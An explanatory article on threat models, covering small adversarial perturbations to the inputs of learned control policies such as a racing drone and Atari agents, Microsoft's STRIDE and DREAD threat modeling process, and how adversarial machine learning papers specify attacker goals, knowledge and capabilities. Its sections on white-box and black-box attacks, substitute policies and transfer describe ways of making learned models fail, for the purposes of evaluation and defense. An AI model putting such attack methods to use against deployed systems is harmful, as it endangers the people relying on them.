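# Threat models for attacks on learned policies: small input perturbations and secure system design

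## What are a learned policy, an adversarial perturbation and a threat model?

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. In a learned policy, the rule is a neural network whose parameters come from training. The network turns measurements such as camera pixels or joint angles into actions such as a steering angle, a motor command or a move in a game. An adversarial perturbation is a change an attacker makes to those measurements so that the network picks a bad action. Researchers who study such attacks use "threat model" to mean a description of the attacker they assume, while software engineers often use it to mean an analysis of a product's design.

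### From a camera frame to an action

*SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned policy that flies a racing drone through a course of gates using only onboard sensors and computation. Software removes the lens distortion from the drone's colour camera image, crops it and maps it to a fixed resolution, so that cameras on different drones give comparable pictures. A neural network called GateNet then marks each pixel as gate (1) or not gate (0), and the software shrinks this mask to 64 by 64 entries. The policy receives the mask, the drone's measured rotation rates, the speeds of its four propellers and a list of where the next gates are. It combines these with a memory of earlier frames and outputs four numbers between 0 and 1, each the share of full power for one motor. This cycle repeats 90 times a second, so at its top speed of 21 metres per second the drone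 travels about 23 centimetres between commands.

That list of inputs does not include the drone's position. Position is part of the true state, a complete description of the system at one instant, which here also includes velocity, orientation, camera angle and any disturbance pushing on the airframe. An observation is the partial, noisy record from the sensors. During training, a simulator supplied the true position and velocity to aid learning, but in flight the network has to infer them from observations, and it can be wrong even without an attacker. The drone's software moves on to the next gate in its list when the estimated position passes the current one. Verraest and colleagues first set the threshold for this switch at the plane of the gate, but small estimation errors sometimes kept it from triggering, so they moved the threshold to 15 centimetres short of the gate.

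Even a perfect sensor can leave the state ambiguous, a problem called perceptual aliasing. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each requiring a different action.

An attacker who alters observations exploits the same gap between state and observation. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, describe the attack in three steps. The sensors turn the state sₜ at time t into an observation oₜ = h(sₜ). The attacker adds a perturbation δₜ, so the policy π chooses the action aₜ = π(oₜ + δₜ). The next state sₜ₊₁ then follows from the true state sₜ and the action aₜ, according to the physics of the system. The perturbation does not directly affect this last step, so altered pixels can harm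 a drone only if its motors respond to them.

"Raw input" means the data as the policy receives it, and the stage at which that happens depends on the system. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked policies that play Atari video games. Their preprocessing converts the screen to brightness values, resizes it to 84 by 84 pixels, scales every value to lie between 0 and 1 and stacks the last four frames, which gives the network 28,224 numbers. An attacker can change any of them by a thousandth. The entries in the drone's mask are either 0 or 1, so an attacker can't change them by such small amounts. A slight change to the camera image affects that policy's input only if it makes GateNet relabel some pixels.

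Most of the policies in this literature come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The drone earns reward for approaching and passing through the next gate, and loses some for spinning too fast. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment onward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The drone's designers used 0.997, which corresponds to a horizon of roughly 333 steps, or a little under four seconds of flight. Training searches for parameters that maximize the expected return. The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and probabilities for the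 next state that depend only on the current state and action. In an MDP the agent observes the state itself. The drone's designers use a variant of the partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives only observations.

Papers often blur this distinction in their notation. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to reinforcement learning, warns that authors often write the symbol for the state where the policy receives an observation. Huang and colleagues do this too, defining a policy as a function from states to actions, or to a probability distribution over actions, and adding that the states may be images. When such a paper describes an attacker who changes "the state", the attacker usually changes the image without moving the ball in the game.

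### Adversarial examples

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model err. In one of its examples, a small calculated change to the pixels of a panda photograph makes an image classifier label the panda a gibbon with high confidence. In another, researchers print an altered picture of a washing machine on ordinary paper and photograph it with a phone, and the classifier labels the washing machine a safe.

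The definition does not limit the size of the change or even require an original image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt it for that reason in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They consider an adversarial example special because an adversary supplied it, whatever it looks like. They acknowledge that much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a small alteration of an input that the model had handled correctly. They trace this usage to an early and surprising finding by Szegedy and colleagues that image classifiers fail on pictures that look unchanged to a person.

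Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use the narrow definition. In a footnote, they discuss audio, produced by other researchers, that a phone interprets as a spoken command and a human listener hears as noise. They write that these recordings are not strictly adversarial examples, since they do not resemble any original input. The recordings do qualify under the broad definition, which suits questions of security better because the phone's owner suffers the same harm whether or not the audio resembles an original input. The narrow definition is easier to study because experimenters can measure similarity and hold it fixed.

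An adversarial perturbation is the difference between an altered input and the original, so the term applies only where an original exists. An attacker chooses the perturbation to do the most damage of any available change, whereas sensor noise is random.

A classifier makes a mistake when it assigns the wrong label. Mistakes are harder to define for a policy, because many actions may be acceptable at a given moment and the harm from a poor one may show up only later. Researchers often measure the damage as a fall in return, but this can miss safety violations. Fan and colleagues point to earlier studies in which altered observations led a controller to break its safety limits with no loss of task reward.

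### Measuring the size of a perturbation

To say that a perturbation is small, one needs a measure of size. The usual ones are norms, which reduce a list of changes to a single number. For a list v, Carlini and Wagner give the general formula ‖v‖ₚ = (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and different values of p give different measures:

- l∞ (l-infinity) is the largest change to any single entry.
- l2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them, take the root.
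- l1 is the sum of the absolute changes, which *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also lists under the name Manhattan distance.
- l0 is the number of entries that changed at all. It is a count and not strictly a norm, since doubling every change leaves it the same.

This example uses an image of three grey pixels and three ways of altering it. The pixels have brightness 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

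| Alteration | Change to each pixel | l∞ | l2 | l1 | l0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels, slightly | +0.03, 0, −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 2 |
| All three pixels, slightly | +0.04, +0.04, −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.069 | 0.12 | 3 |
| One pixel, more strongly | 0, 0, −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1 |

The budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest perturbation that an attacker may make, and it has meaning only when the norm is specified. An l∞ budget of 0.05 allows the attacker to alter all three pixels slightly but not to darken one of them by 0.12. An l0 budget of one pixel allows the second change but not the first. An l1 budget of 0.12 allows either change.

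The measures differ more for larger inputs. Suppose an attacker changes every one of the 28,224 numbers in the Atari input by 1/255, a single step on the brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. The change has an l∞ size of about 0.004, an l1 size of about 111 and an l2 size of about 0.66, which is less than the 1.0 from turning one black pixel white. Carlini and Wagner made the image classifier Inception v3 mislabel pictures with a similar change, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no viewer can detect.

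Researchers chose these norms partly to approximate human perception, but Carlini and Wagner concede that none of them matches it perfectly. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can produce a large l2 distance, though a person would hardly notice. For inputs other than images, the link to perception disappears, and what a given budget means depends on the input's units. Fan and colleagues apply their l∞ budget to the sensor values before any rescaling inside the controller, so they set it separately for different tasks, from 0.003 in a driving simulator to 0.20 in some simulated robot tasks. Those two figures alone are not enough to determine which attacker is stronger.

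### Two meanings of "threat model"

In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), Adam Shostack, who ran the threat modeling process in Microsoft's development programme, described how security professionals use the phrase "threat model". He declined to impose a single definition and distinguished two uses by the questions that go with them.

A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attackers a system is supposed to withstand. The system's security requirements follow from these assumptions. For the racing drone, the assumptions might be that the attacker knows the network's parameters, can change each pixel of the camera image by up to 0.01, cannot tamper with the other sensors, and wants the drone to crash.

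"Threat model" can also mean an analysis of a system's design. For the same drone, engineers would map the camera, GateNet, the policy, the stored list of gate positions and the motor controllers, work out what could go wrong at each, and record what they plan to do about it. The analysis should cover a person with access to the drone's storage, who could move a gate in the list by two metres without changing any pixels. The assumptions in the previous paragraph don't include this attack.

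Shostack observes that the word "threat" is ambiguous. It can mean an attacker, such as a rival team with a laser pointer, or an event that might happen, such as a drone leaving the course and hitting a spectator.

Research on attacks against learned policies uses the first meaning. Huang and colleagues say their threat model covers "adversaries capable of introducing small perturbations to the raw input of the policy". Fan and colleagues describe, under the heading "Threat Model", what their attacker knows about the controller and how much the attacker may change each sensor value. Carlini and Wagner, in a section of the same name, assume an attacker with complete access to the network.

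The second meaning is the one used in *Threat Modeling* (2004), by Frank Swiderski and Window Snyder. Shostack places the book in a line of Microsoft methods going back to an internal document from 1999. A Microsoft engineer who recommended it in Microsoft's *Book Review* (2005) summed up threat modeling as understanding the threats to an application and deciding how to mitigate them. The reviewer said the book helps program managers, developers and testers build and maintain threat models throughout development, so a threat model in this sense is a working document that changes with the product.

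"Threat model" usually refers to the assumptions and "threat modeling" to the design process, though engineers also call the document produced by that process a threat model. The two depend on each other, since engineers cannot judge what might go wrong without some idea of who might cause it. This is easier to specify for an experiment than for a product. Shostack notes that makers of widely deployed software struggle to estimate attackers' resources and motives because the same program runs in many different settings. An experimenter can set ε to 0.01, but the drone's engineers would have to find out who could reach the camera feed and whether anyone with that access would have reason to keep changes within that limit.

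## How do engineers use threat modeling to design secure software?

Software engineers use threat modeling to find security flaws in a design, preferably before they build it. Much of the published method comes from Microsoft, where engineers kept rewriting it. In slides from a 2008 talk, Shostack counted more than one new process a year over almost a decade. Swiderski and Snyder's 2004 book, *Threat Modeling*, describes one of those versions.

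### From an internal memo to a published method

Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, urged every Microsoft product team to look for six types of threat while a product was still being designed: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (STRIDE). They also defined some terms that people tend to mix up. A threat is any possible event, malicious or accidental, that would have an undesirable effect on the system. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit it. On a website with a login form, the theft of a password is a threat, sending passwords unencrypted is a vulnerability, and recording the traffic on a café's wireless network is an attack.

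Kohnfelder and Garg considered some denial-of-service threats too hard to prevent, and accepted that a team might leave these unfixed if it had identified them and could give its reasons.

In *20 Years of STRIDE*, Shostack says the memo appeared in an internal journal and outsiders could not read it for more than a decade. He contrasts it with a paper on smart cards that he and Bruce Schneier wrote at about the same time. In that paper, experts analysed a technology and reported their conclusions, whereas Kohnfelder and Garg wrote the memo for the people building the products, who would have to do the analysis themselves.

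Michael Howard and David LeBlanc brought the approach to a wider audience in *Writing Secure Code* (2001, with a second edition in 2002). Howard later described a typical session in CODE Magazine. Up to ten people, including designers, programmers, testers and documentation writers, meet at a whiteboard, led by the colleague who knows most about security. They break the application into components and look for threats to each, leaving the solutions for later meetings. Howard roughly estimated from experience that threat analysis found about half of the bugs, while testing and code analysis found the rest. This explains why Microsoft would not consider a product's design complete without a threat model.

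### Seeing the application as an adversary does

Swiderski and Snyder's book follows the order of the threat modeling process, according to the contents list reproduced by the bookseller Powell's. It starts with how an adversary sees an application, then covers constraining and modeling the application, writing a threat profile, and, later, testing. *Threat Modeling* (Burns, 2005), a paper written for a security certification, adapts the procedure step by step.

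Suppose a company lets its clients sign in to a website to read their invoices. A client types a name and password into a form, and a login program on the company's server compares them with a database of accounts and records the attempt in a log. Staff create the accounts and read the log through a separate administration program.

The team begins with entry and exit points, where data enters or leaves the application. The login form is one entry point, and the administration program provides another, internal one. Meier, Mackman and colleagues (2003), in *Threat Modeling*, a chapter of a Microsoft guide to web security, advise teams to include internal entry points because an attacker may bypass the public ones and reach them directly. The page that a client sees after a failed login is an exit point. If its message for a wrong password differs from its message for an unknown name, a stranger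 can use the difference to find out who the company's clients are.

Next, the team lists the assets, which are the things an adversary would want to reach or damage. Burns allows for abstract assets as well as physical ones, so the list might include the passwords, the invoices, the clients' ability to sign in and the company's reputation. The team then defines trust levels, which describe the privileges that outside people and programs have at each entry point. An anonymous visitor may submit the form, a signed-in client may read that client's own invoices, and an administrator may create accounts. The team numbers each entry point, asset and trust level so that it can refer to them when it lists threats.

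### Bounding and drawing the system

To limit the analysis, the team writes down its assumptions. Use scenarios describe how the company does and does not intend people to use the system. For example, the company might support signing in from an ordinary browser but not from a client's automated script. External dependencies are things the system relies on but does not control, such as the database software. Implementation assumptions cover features that developers have not yet written, such as a password reset.

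The team also keeps internal and external notes on security. Internal notes explain concessions, such as why the company still accepts short passwords on old accounts. External notes tell users what they need to know, such as never to share a password. Burns advises against relying on such a warning to deal with a threat, since doing so makes the user responsible for security.

The team can now draw a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves through the system. *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and other Microsoft engineers, describes the usual symbols. Rectangles are external entities, the people and systems outside the team's control (here the clients and the administrators). Circles are processes, or running programs, and pairs of parallel lines are data stores, such as the accounts database and the log. Arrows show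 data moving between them. Burns suggests starting with a single circle for the whole system, then breaking it down in more detailed diagrams.

Hernan and colleagues offer rules of thumb for spotting a bad diagram. Every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads it, and a process has to carry the data in each direction. A first sketch of the login system might show only the client, the login program, the database and the log. This sketch is incomplete because it shows nobody creating the accounts or reading the log. The corrected diagram adds the administrators and their program, which is probably a more valuable target than the login form.

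A dotted line marks a trust boundary, where the two sides operate with different privileges. One separates the clients' browsers from the company's server. Hernan and colleagues advise treating everything on the far side as an external entity that could do anything. If the web page limits names to 30 characters, an attacker can bypass the page and send the server a 30,000-character name, so the login program has to check the length again. Meier and colleagues give the same advice as a general rule that code should assume any data received from across a trust boundary is malicious and validate it.

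### Writing the threat profile

The threat profile lists the goals an adversary might have and the vulnerabilities that would let the adversary achieve them. Burns has the team follow the data from each entry point through the processes that handle it and ask what an adversary could do to an asset along the way, such as read it, change it, make it unavailable, or reach it while posing as another user. The team then sorts the answers into the STRIDE categories. Hernan and colleagues pair each category with the security property it threatens.

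| Category | Property under threat | Example in the login system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone signs in with a client's stolen password |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes a stored password record to take over an account |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An administrator deletes an account and denies it, and the log cannot settle the matter |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An eavesdropper reads a password on its way to the server |
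| Denial of service | Availability | Someone enters wrong passwords until the site locks a client out |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A client gains an administrator's powers |

STRIDE's categories overlap. For example, signing in with an administrator's stolen password is both spoofing and elevation of privilege. Hernan and colleagues tell teams not to worry much about the label as long as they record the threat. The lack of a category for physical harm is a more serious problem. The University of Wisconsin's *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a textbook chapter co-written by the person who devised the acronym, points out this gap. An attacker who changes a medical device's settings has tampered with it, but none of the six categories prompts the team to ask whether the patient could be hurt.

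To investigate a threat, the team can draw a threat tree, with the threat at the top and the conditions that would make it possible below. Meier and colleagues give the example of an attacker who obtains login details by monitoring a network. This attack works only if the site sends the details unencrypted and the attacker is watching the traffic with suitable tools, so encrypting the connection is enough to stop it. Where any one of several conditions would be enough, the team has to block them all. In Howard's version, the attacker can watch the traffic by tapping the network or by taking over a router, so securing the router alone does not stop the attack. Burns describes any unblocked route from a condition to the threat as a vulnerability.

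#### Scoring threats with DREAD

A team rarely has time to deal with every threat at once. Howard ranks them by multiplying the damage a threat would do by its likelihood, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Swiderski and Snyder's book uses a more elaborate score called DREAD, for damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Burns rates each from 1 to 10 and takes the average. Meier and colleagues rate each from 1 to 3 and add them up, and they score two threats that apply to the login form:

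| Question | Stealing a password by monitoring the network | Typing database commands into the form |
|---|---|---|
| How great is the damage? | 3 | 3 |
| How easy is the attack to reproduce? | 3 | 3 |
| How easy is it to launch? | 2 | 3 |
| How many users does it affect? | 2 | 3 |
| How easy is the weakness to find? | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 14 |

Totals from 12 to 15 count as high risk, 8 to 11 as medium and 5 to 7 as low, so both threats rank high. Shostack objected that DREAD adds numbers without defining their scales, which risks making a judgement look like a calculation. He thought Microsoft adopted it because people assumed that a threat modeling method must include a way to rate risk.

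Meier and colleagues describe each value in words, which answers part of his objection, but their descriptions leave a lot to the scorer's judgment. A damage rating of 3 is for an attacker who can subvert the security system, and a 2 is for a leak of sensitive information. A stolen password could fit either description. A team that chose 2 would get a total of 11 and move the threat from high risk to medium. Adding the ratings creates another problem, because a leak of trivial information (damage 1) that scores 3 on everything else totals 13 and outranks the stolen password. Howard's formula would give a near-certain threat with minimal damage only 10 points out of 100. The scale itself can also cause confusion, because the text of the chapter by Meier and colleagues assigns 1 to "High", while its rating table assigns 3.

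### Testing against the model and keeping it current

Engineers use the finished document as a design specification and a guide for testing, since each threat suggests a test. For the login system, a tester would try to sign in over an unencrypted connection, type database commands into the name field, and send names far longer than the form allows. Swiderski and Snyder also use the model to focus code reviews on the code an attacker can reach. Their appendices contain complete threat models for three fictional products. The Microsoft reviewer recommended these as reference material but found the rest of the book very repetitive.

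Meier and colleagues advise returning to the model throughout a product's life because nobody finds every threat in one pass and because applications change. Hernan and colleagues illustrate the second reason with data that a program writes to a database. While the program and database are on the same machine, the data stays inside a trust boundary and deserves less attention than anything arriving from the internet. If the company later moves the database to a remote machine, the data crosses a network, where someone could read or alter it, so the old analysis no longer holds, even though the code may hardly change.

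### Microsoft's simpler process of 2008

By 2008 Microsoft wanted a process that engineers could follow without a security specialist. Shostack estimated that most of the people doing threat modeling there had received at most two hours of training in the previous few years. The published methods were demanding, with nine steps in one book and as many as eleven elsewhere. Many engineers could make no sense of the advice to "think like an attacker" but were reluctant to admit it. Shostack would show security experts how this felt by asking them to think like a professional chef.

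The new process had four steps: diagram the system, enumerate the threats, mitigate them and validate the result. For the second step, Microsoft replaced open brainstorming with a technique called STRIDE per element. Engineers go through the diagram and check each symbol only for the categories that usually affect it:

- External entities: spoofing and repudiation.
- Processes: all six categories.
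- Data flows and data stores: tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. A store that serves as a log also raises repudiation, since deleting an entry can hide what someone did.

The login system has two external entities, two processes, two data stores and eight data flows, if each movement of data gets its own arrow. These require 46 checks, plus one for the log. Shostack says typical diagrams contain between 10 and 150 elements, so larger systems can require many more checks. He based the list on the kinds of flaws that Microsoft issues security updates for, and he expected organizations with other concerns to extend or replace it.

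For the mitigation step, Microsoft ranked four responses in order of preference. The first is to redesign the system to remove the threat. If the accounts database contains clients' dates of birth, for example, the company might stop collecting them. The second is to use a standard mitigation, such as an access control list, which specifies who may read a file. The third is to use a mitigation unique to the product, such as an encryption scheme the team devised, though Microsoft advised caution with these. The last is to accept the risk, where company policy permits. Shostack wanted every threat to come with possible fixes, because engineers find it frustrating to hear about a problem without a suggested fix. He also recommended recording threats as bugs and mitigations as features, since developers already know how to manage both.

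To validate the model, the team checks that the diagram matches the finished code, that it has considered the right categories for every element, and that every threat has a mitigation. Passing these checks does not prove the system secure. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge they cannot show that components that individually resist spoofing will still resist it when combined. Threats often appear only when engineers combine systems, because one system breaks an assumption the other relied on. They give the example of connecting a program to the internet when it was not designed for internet use.

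Shostack later reduced threat modeling to four questions, which the University of Wisconsin's *Overview of Threat Modeling* (2025) uses to introduce the subject:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good enough job?

These questions follow the order of the 2008 process but do not require data-flow diagrams or STRIDE, so a team can answer them with whatever method suits it. In *Starting the Threat Modeling Project*, an excerpt from the 2014 first edition of his book on threat modeling, Shostack considers the work most important at the start of a project, when drawing the trust boundaries can still influence the design. He has announced a second edition, subtitled *Designing for Security in an AI World*, for 2 February 2027. It will extend the method to software that contains AI or that developers write with its help.

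### How well does the process find threats?

Hernan and colleagues wrote in 2006 that there was no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model, and Shostack still listed this as an open research problem in 2008. A manager can count the elements in a diagram or the threats in a list, but can't tell from either number what the team missed.

Practitioners report that threat modeling nearly always finds problems. In Microsoft's *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), an employee who had spent about nine months building threat models with customers wrote that every engagement had uncovered insecure design issues. This is evidence that flawed designs are common and that the process finds some of the flaws, but it doesn't show how many remained or whether an experienced consultant would have found as many without the process.

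*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, measured how many threats master's students in computer science missed when they applied STRIDE to an online publishing system for newspapers. Two experts compared each team's threats with the applicable threats in Microsoft's published catalogue of threat trees. In the main part of the study, with 41 students in ten teams, the average team found 21 genuine threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and overlooked 39. Precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, averaged 0.81. Recall, the share of applicable threats that the team found, averaged 0.36. Teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, excluding the time they spent writing them up.

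Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52, and teams that spent longer did not reliably find more. The students rated the method as easy or moderately difficult and did not seem to realize how much they had missed. Another 16 students analysed a version of the system with some security controls already in place and did slightly worse, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31.

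Experienced engineers might well do better than students using the method for the first time, and the study covered only one kind of system. But the experts counted a threat as overlooked only if it appeared in Microsoft's catalogue, so teams could also have missed threats that Microsoft had not thought of.

Scandariato and colleagues also saw signs that the exercise improved the teams' security requirements. The final group of students wrote requirements before and after using STRIDE. At first they assumed that the system would have some way of checking who its users were, but afterwards they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, encrypted transmission, expiring sessions and monitoring for suspicious login attempts. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from STRIDE, because there were only four teams and they knew the system better by the second attempt.

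The choice of checklist seems to matter less than one might expect. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared the productivity and precision of teams using STRIDE per element with those of teams using STRIDE per interaction, in which engineers consider a data flow together with the elements at either end. The teams using STRIDE per interaction did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to the summary in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024).

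Evidence from working organizations is scarcer. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, found few earlier studies of how organizations apply threat modeling. In one such study, *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues introduced formal threat modeling at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems. The benefits they report include preventing the hijacking of five privileged accounts and dealing with vulnerabilities in three public-facing servers. However, they used a framework called Center of Gravity (*Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, 2022), so their results are stronger evidence for threat modeling in general than for STRIDE.

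## What must a threat model state in adversarial machine learning?

A threat model in adversarial machine learning states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. An engineering team can add threats to its list at any time, but an experimenter has to specify all three components before testing a defense, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the defense passed.

### How the scheme developed

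The scheme grew out of work on spam filters and on programs that watch a network for intruders. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sorted attacks by three properties:

- Influence: a causative attack corrupts the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for mistakes in the finished system.
- Specificity: the attacker may need one particular intrusion to get through, or may be content with any.
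- Security violation: an integrity attack gets an intrusion accepted as normal traffic, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defined a threat model as a profile of attackers that describes their motivation and capabilities. Motivation determines which errors matter. A virus author wants the filter to let a malicious file through, while a dishonest merchant may want it to block a competitor's customers.

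These categories suit a filter that accepts or rejects inputs. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, extended the analysis to the whole path of data through a system. In a self-driving car, a camera photographs a sign, software turns the photograph into pixels, a model labels it and the car brakes. An attacker could interfere at any of these stages. Papernot and colleagues counted information about the model among the attacker's capabilities. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, treated the attacker's knowledge as a separate category and divided it into components.

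Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned the scheme into guidelines for testing defenses. They consider the threat model part of the defense because it specifies the conditions under which the defense should work. In March 2025, the US standards agency NIST published a common vocabulary, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues classify attacks by the stage of learning as well as by goals, capabilities and knowledge. They list six capabilities: control of training data, of the model, of test data or of source code, limited control over training labels, and the ability to query the model. In these terms, a small-perturbation attack on a trained policy is an evasion attack. It takes place after deployment, violates integrity and requires control of test data.

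### Goals

An attacker may want a classifier to give any wrong label or one particular wrong label. Researchers often call an attack that seeks a particular label "targeted", but Biggio and Roli warn that others use the word for an attack on particular inputs, whatever error results. Some errors may not matter to the defender. Carlini and colleagues point out that people defending against malware may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

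Attackers can pursue a wider range of goals against policies. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who wants to minimize the policy's expected total reward. Another attacker might want to steer a robot along a chosen path or push it past a safety limit. Availability attacks can also be physical. Papernot and colleagues describe images that make a self-driving car stop immediately, which could block a highway.

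The attacker's goal affects what an experimenter must measure. A rival who wants the racing drone to lose only needs to slow it slightly, while a saboteur who wants it to hit a spectator needs to control where it goes. Counting the frames on which the policy changes its action would not show whether either attack succeeded. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, notes that an attack's effects may take several steps to appear, so the threat model should also specify the period over which harm is counted.

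### Knowledge

Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge into four components: the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, but has to collect similar data and train a surrogate model to estimate the rest. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals.

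For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the environment and the reward function serve much of the purpose of training data. In the threat model of He and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the policy's structure, parameters and training algorithm, and has information about the environment. A black-box attacker knows nothing of the policy's internals but can interact with the same environment when no attack is under way, which is enough to train a substitute policy and design perturbations against it. In their example, the victim has learned to balance a pole on a cart using an algorithm called PPO. The attacker doesn't know which algorithm the victim used and trains a substitute with a different one, DQN. The method relies on transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task.

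Even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Biggio and Roli observe that anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and that an animal classifier must have learned from pictures of animals. Someone attacking an Atari policy knows the rules of the game and can obtain a copy of the game to practise on.

The label "black-box" also covers different attackers. Vassilev and colleagues allow a black-box attacker to query the model. *RedPhys* (2026), which describes a platform for testing models that interpret and act on physical scenes, uses the same label for an attacker who prepares each input in advance, without querying the victim, and gets one attempt. A useful threat model therefore specifies how many queries the attacker may make and what each query returns, such as the chosen action alone or the probability of every action.

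### Capabilities

A threat model must state how the attacker is limited, because no defense could succeed against an attacker without limits. Carlini and colleagues note that such an attacker could flip bits in the network's parameters or change an image until it showed something else. The usual limit is the budget ε, which caps the distance D(x, x′) between the original input x and the altered input x′. Other problems call for other limits, so an attacker disguising malware, for example, can change as much of the program as necessary, provided it still does its damage.

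A policy makes decisions repeatedly, so its threat model should specify, in addition to the norm and ε, which sensors the attacker can alter, on how many time steps, and whether the budget applies to each observation or to the whole episode. He et al. set an l2 limit on each observation but no limit on how many observations the attacker may alter. Time also constrains the attacker. The racing drone acts 90 times a second, so an attacker who calculates a new perturbation for each frame has about 11 milliseconds per frame. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) includes computational effort among an attacker's capabilities for a similar reason.

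A threat model must also state where the attacker's changes enter the system. Papernot and colleagues distinguish attackers who can edit the model's input directly from those whose changes must survive earlier processing. For the drone, the first group could edit GateNet's mask, while the second could only alter the camera image. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a 2026 survey, adds physical proximity, since an attacker who relies on printed patterns or sound has to get them near the robot.

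### Two measures of robustness

Once the budget and the goal are fixed, robustness becomes a quantity that one could in principle compute. Carlini and colleagues give two common definitions. The worst-case loss within a budget is

E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ within distance ε of x.

Here f is the model, y is the correct answer, L measures how bad the model's output is, and E is the average over ordinary inputs. For a policy, L might be 1 when the action is unacceptable and 0 otherwise. A designer can use this measure to see how much harm an attacker with a given budget could do.

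The average smallest successful perturbation is

E[ min D(x, x′) ], with the minimum over all x′ that achieve the attacker's goal.

This tells a designer how large a change an attacker needs. It doesn't require a budget, but it does require a definition of success.

The two measures can rank policies differently. Suppose an experimenter tests two policies on the same four observations and finds the smallest perturbation that makes each one choose an unacceptable action:

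| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Observation 1 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Observation 2 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Observation 3 | 0.030 | 0.014 |
| Observation 4 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| Average smallest perturbation | 0.0215 | 0.0135 |
| Failures with a budget of 0.01 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Failures with a budget of 0.02 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Policy A looks better on average, but a designer confident that attackers cannot exceed 0.01 should choose policy B. A designer less sure of that limit can plot performance against increasing attack strength, which Biggio and Roli call a security evaluation curve. The average is especially misleading if the attacker can choose when to strike, because they will wait for an observation like the first one.

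In practice, researchers can usually only bound these quantities. Schwinn and colleagues note that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard in most practical settings, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. A successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and a certificate, which is a proof covering every allowed perturbation, gives an upper bound. If an attack turns a car's steering by 8 degrees and a certificate rules out more than 20, the worst case is between 8 and 20 degrees. Researchers learn much less from a failed attack, since a better one might succeed.

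### Making a claim that an experiment can refute

A developer who says only that a policy is "robust" has not made a testable claim. Critics could refute it by replacing the camera image with a blank one, or the developer could dismiss every successful attack as unreasonable. Carlini and colleagues therefore argue that a defense needs a threat model, even when its designers are not worried about criminals. Some researchers, for example, imagine an attacker to help them look for rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search may find it.

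Suppose a developer trains a policy to play Pong from the 28,224 brightness values described earlier. Two reports on this policy each state that its average score will fall by no more than two points under attack. Both assume a white-box attacker who can alter every observation. Report A assumes that the change to each observation has an l2 size of at most 1.0, and report B assumes an l∞ size of at most 0.01.

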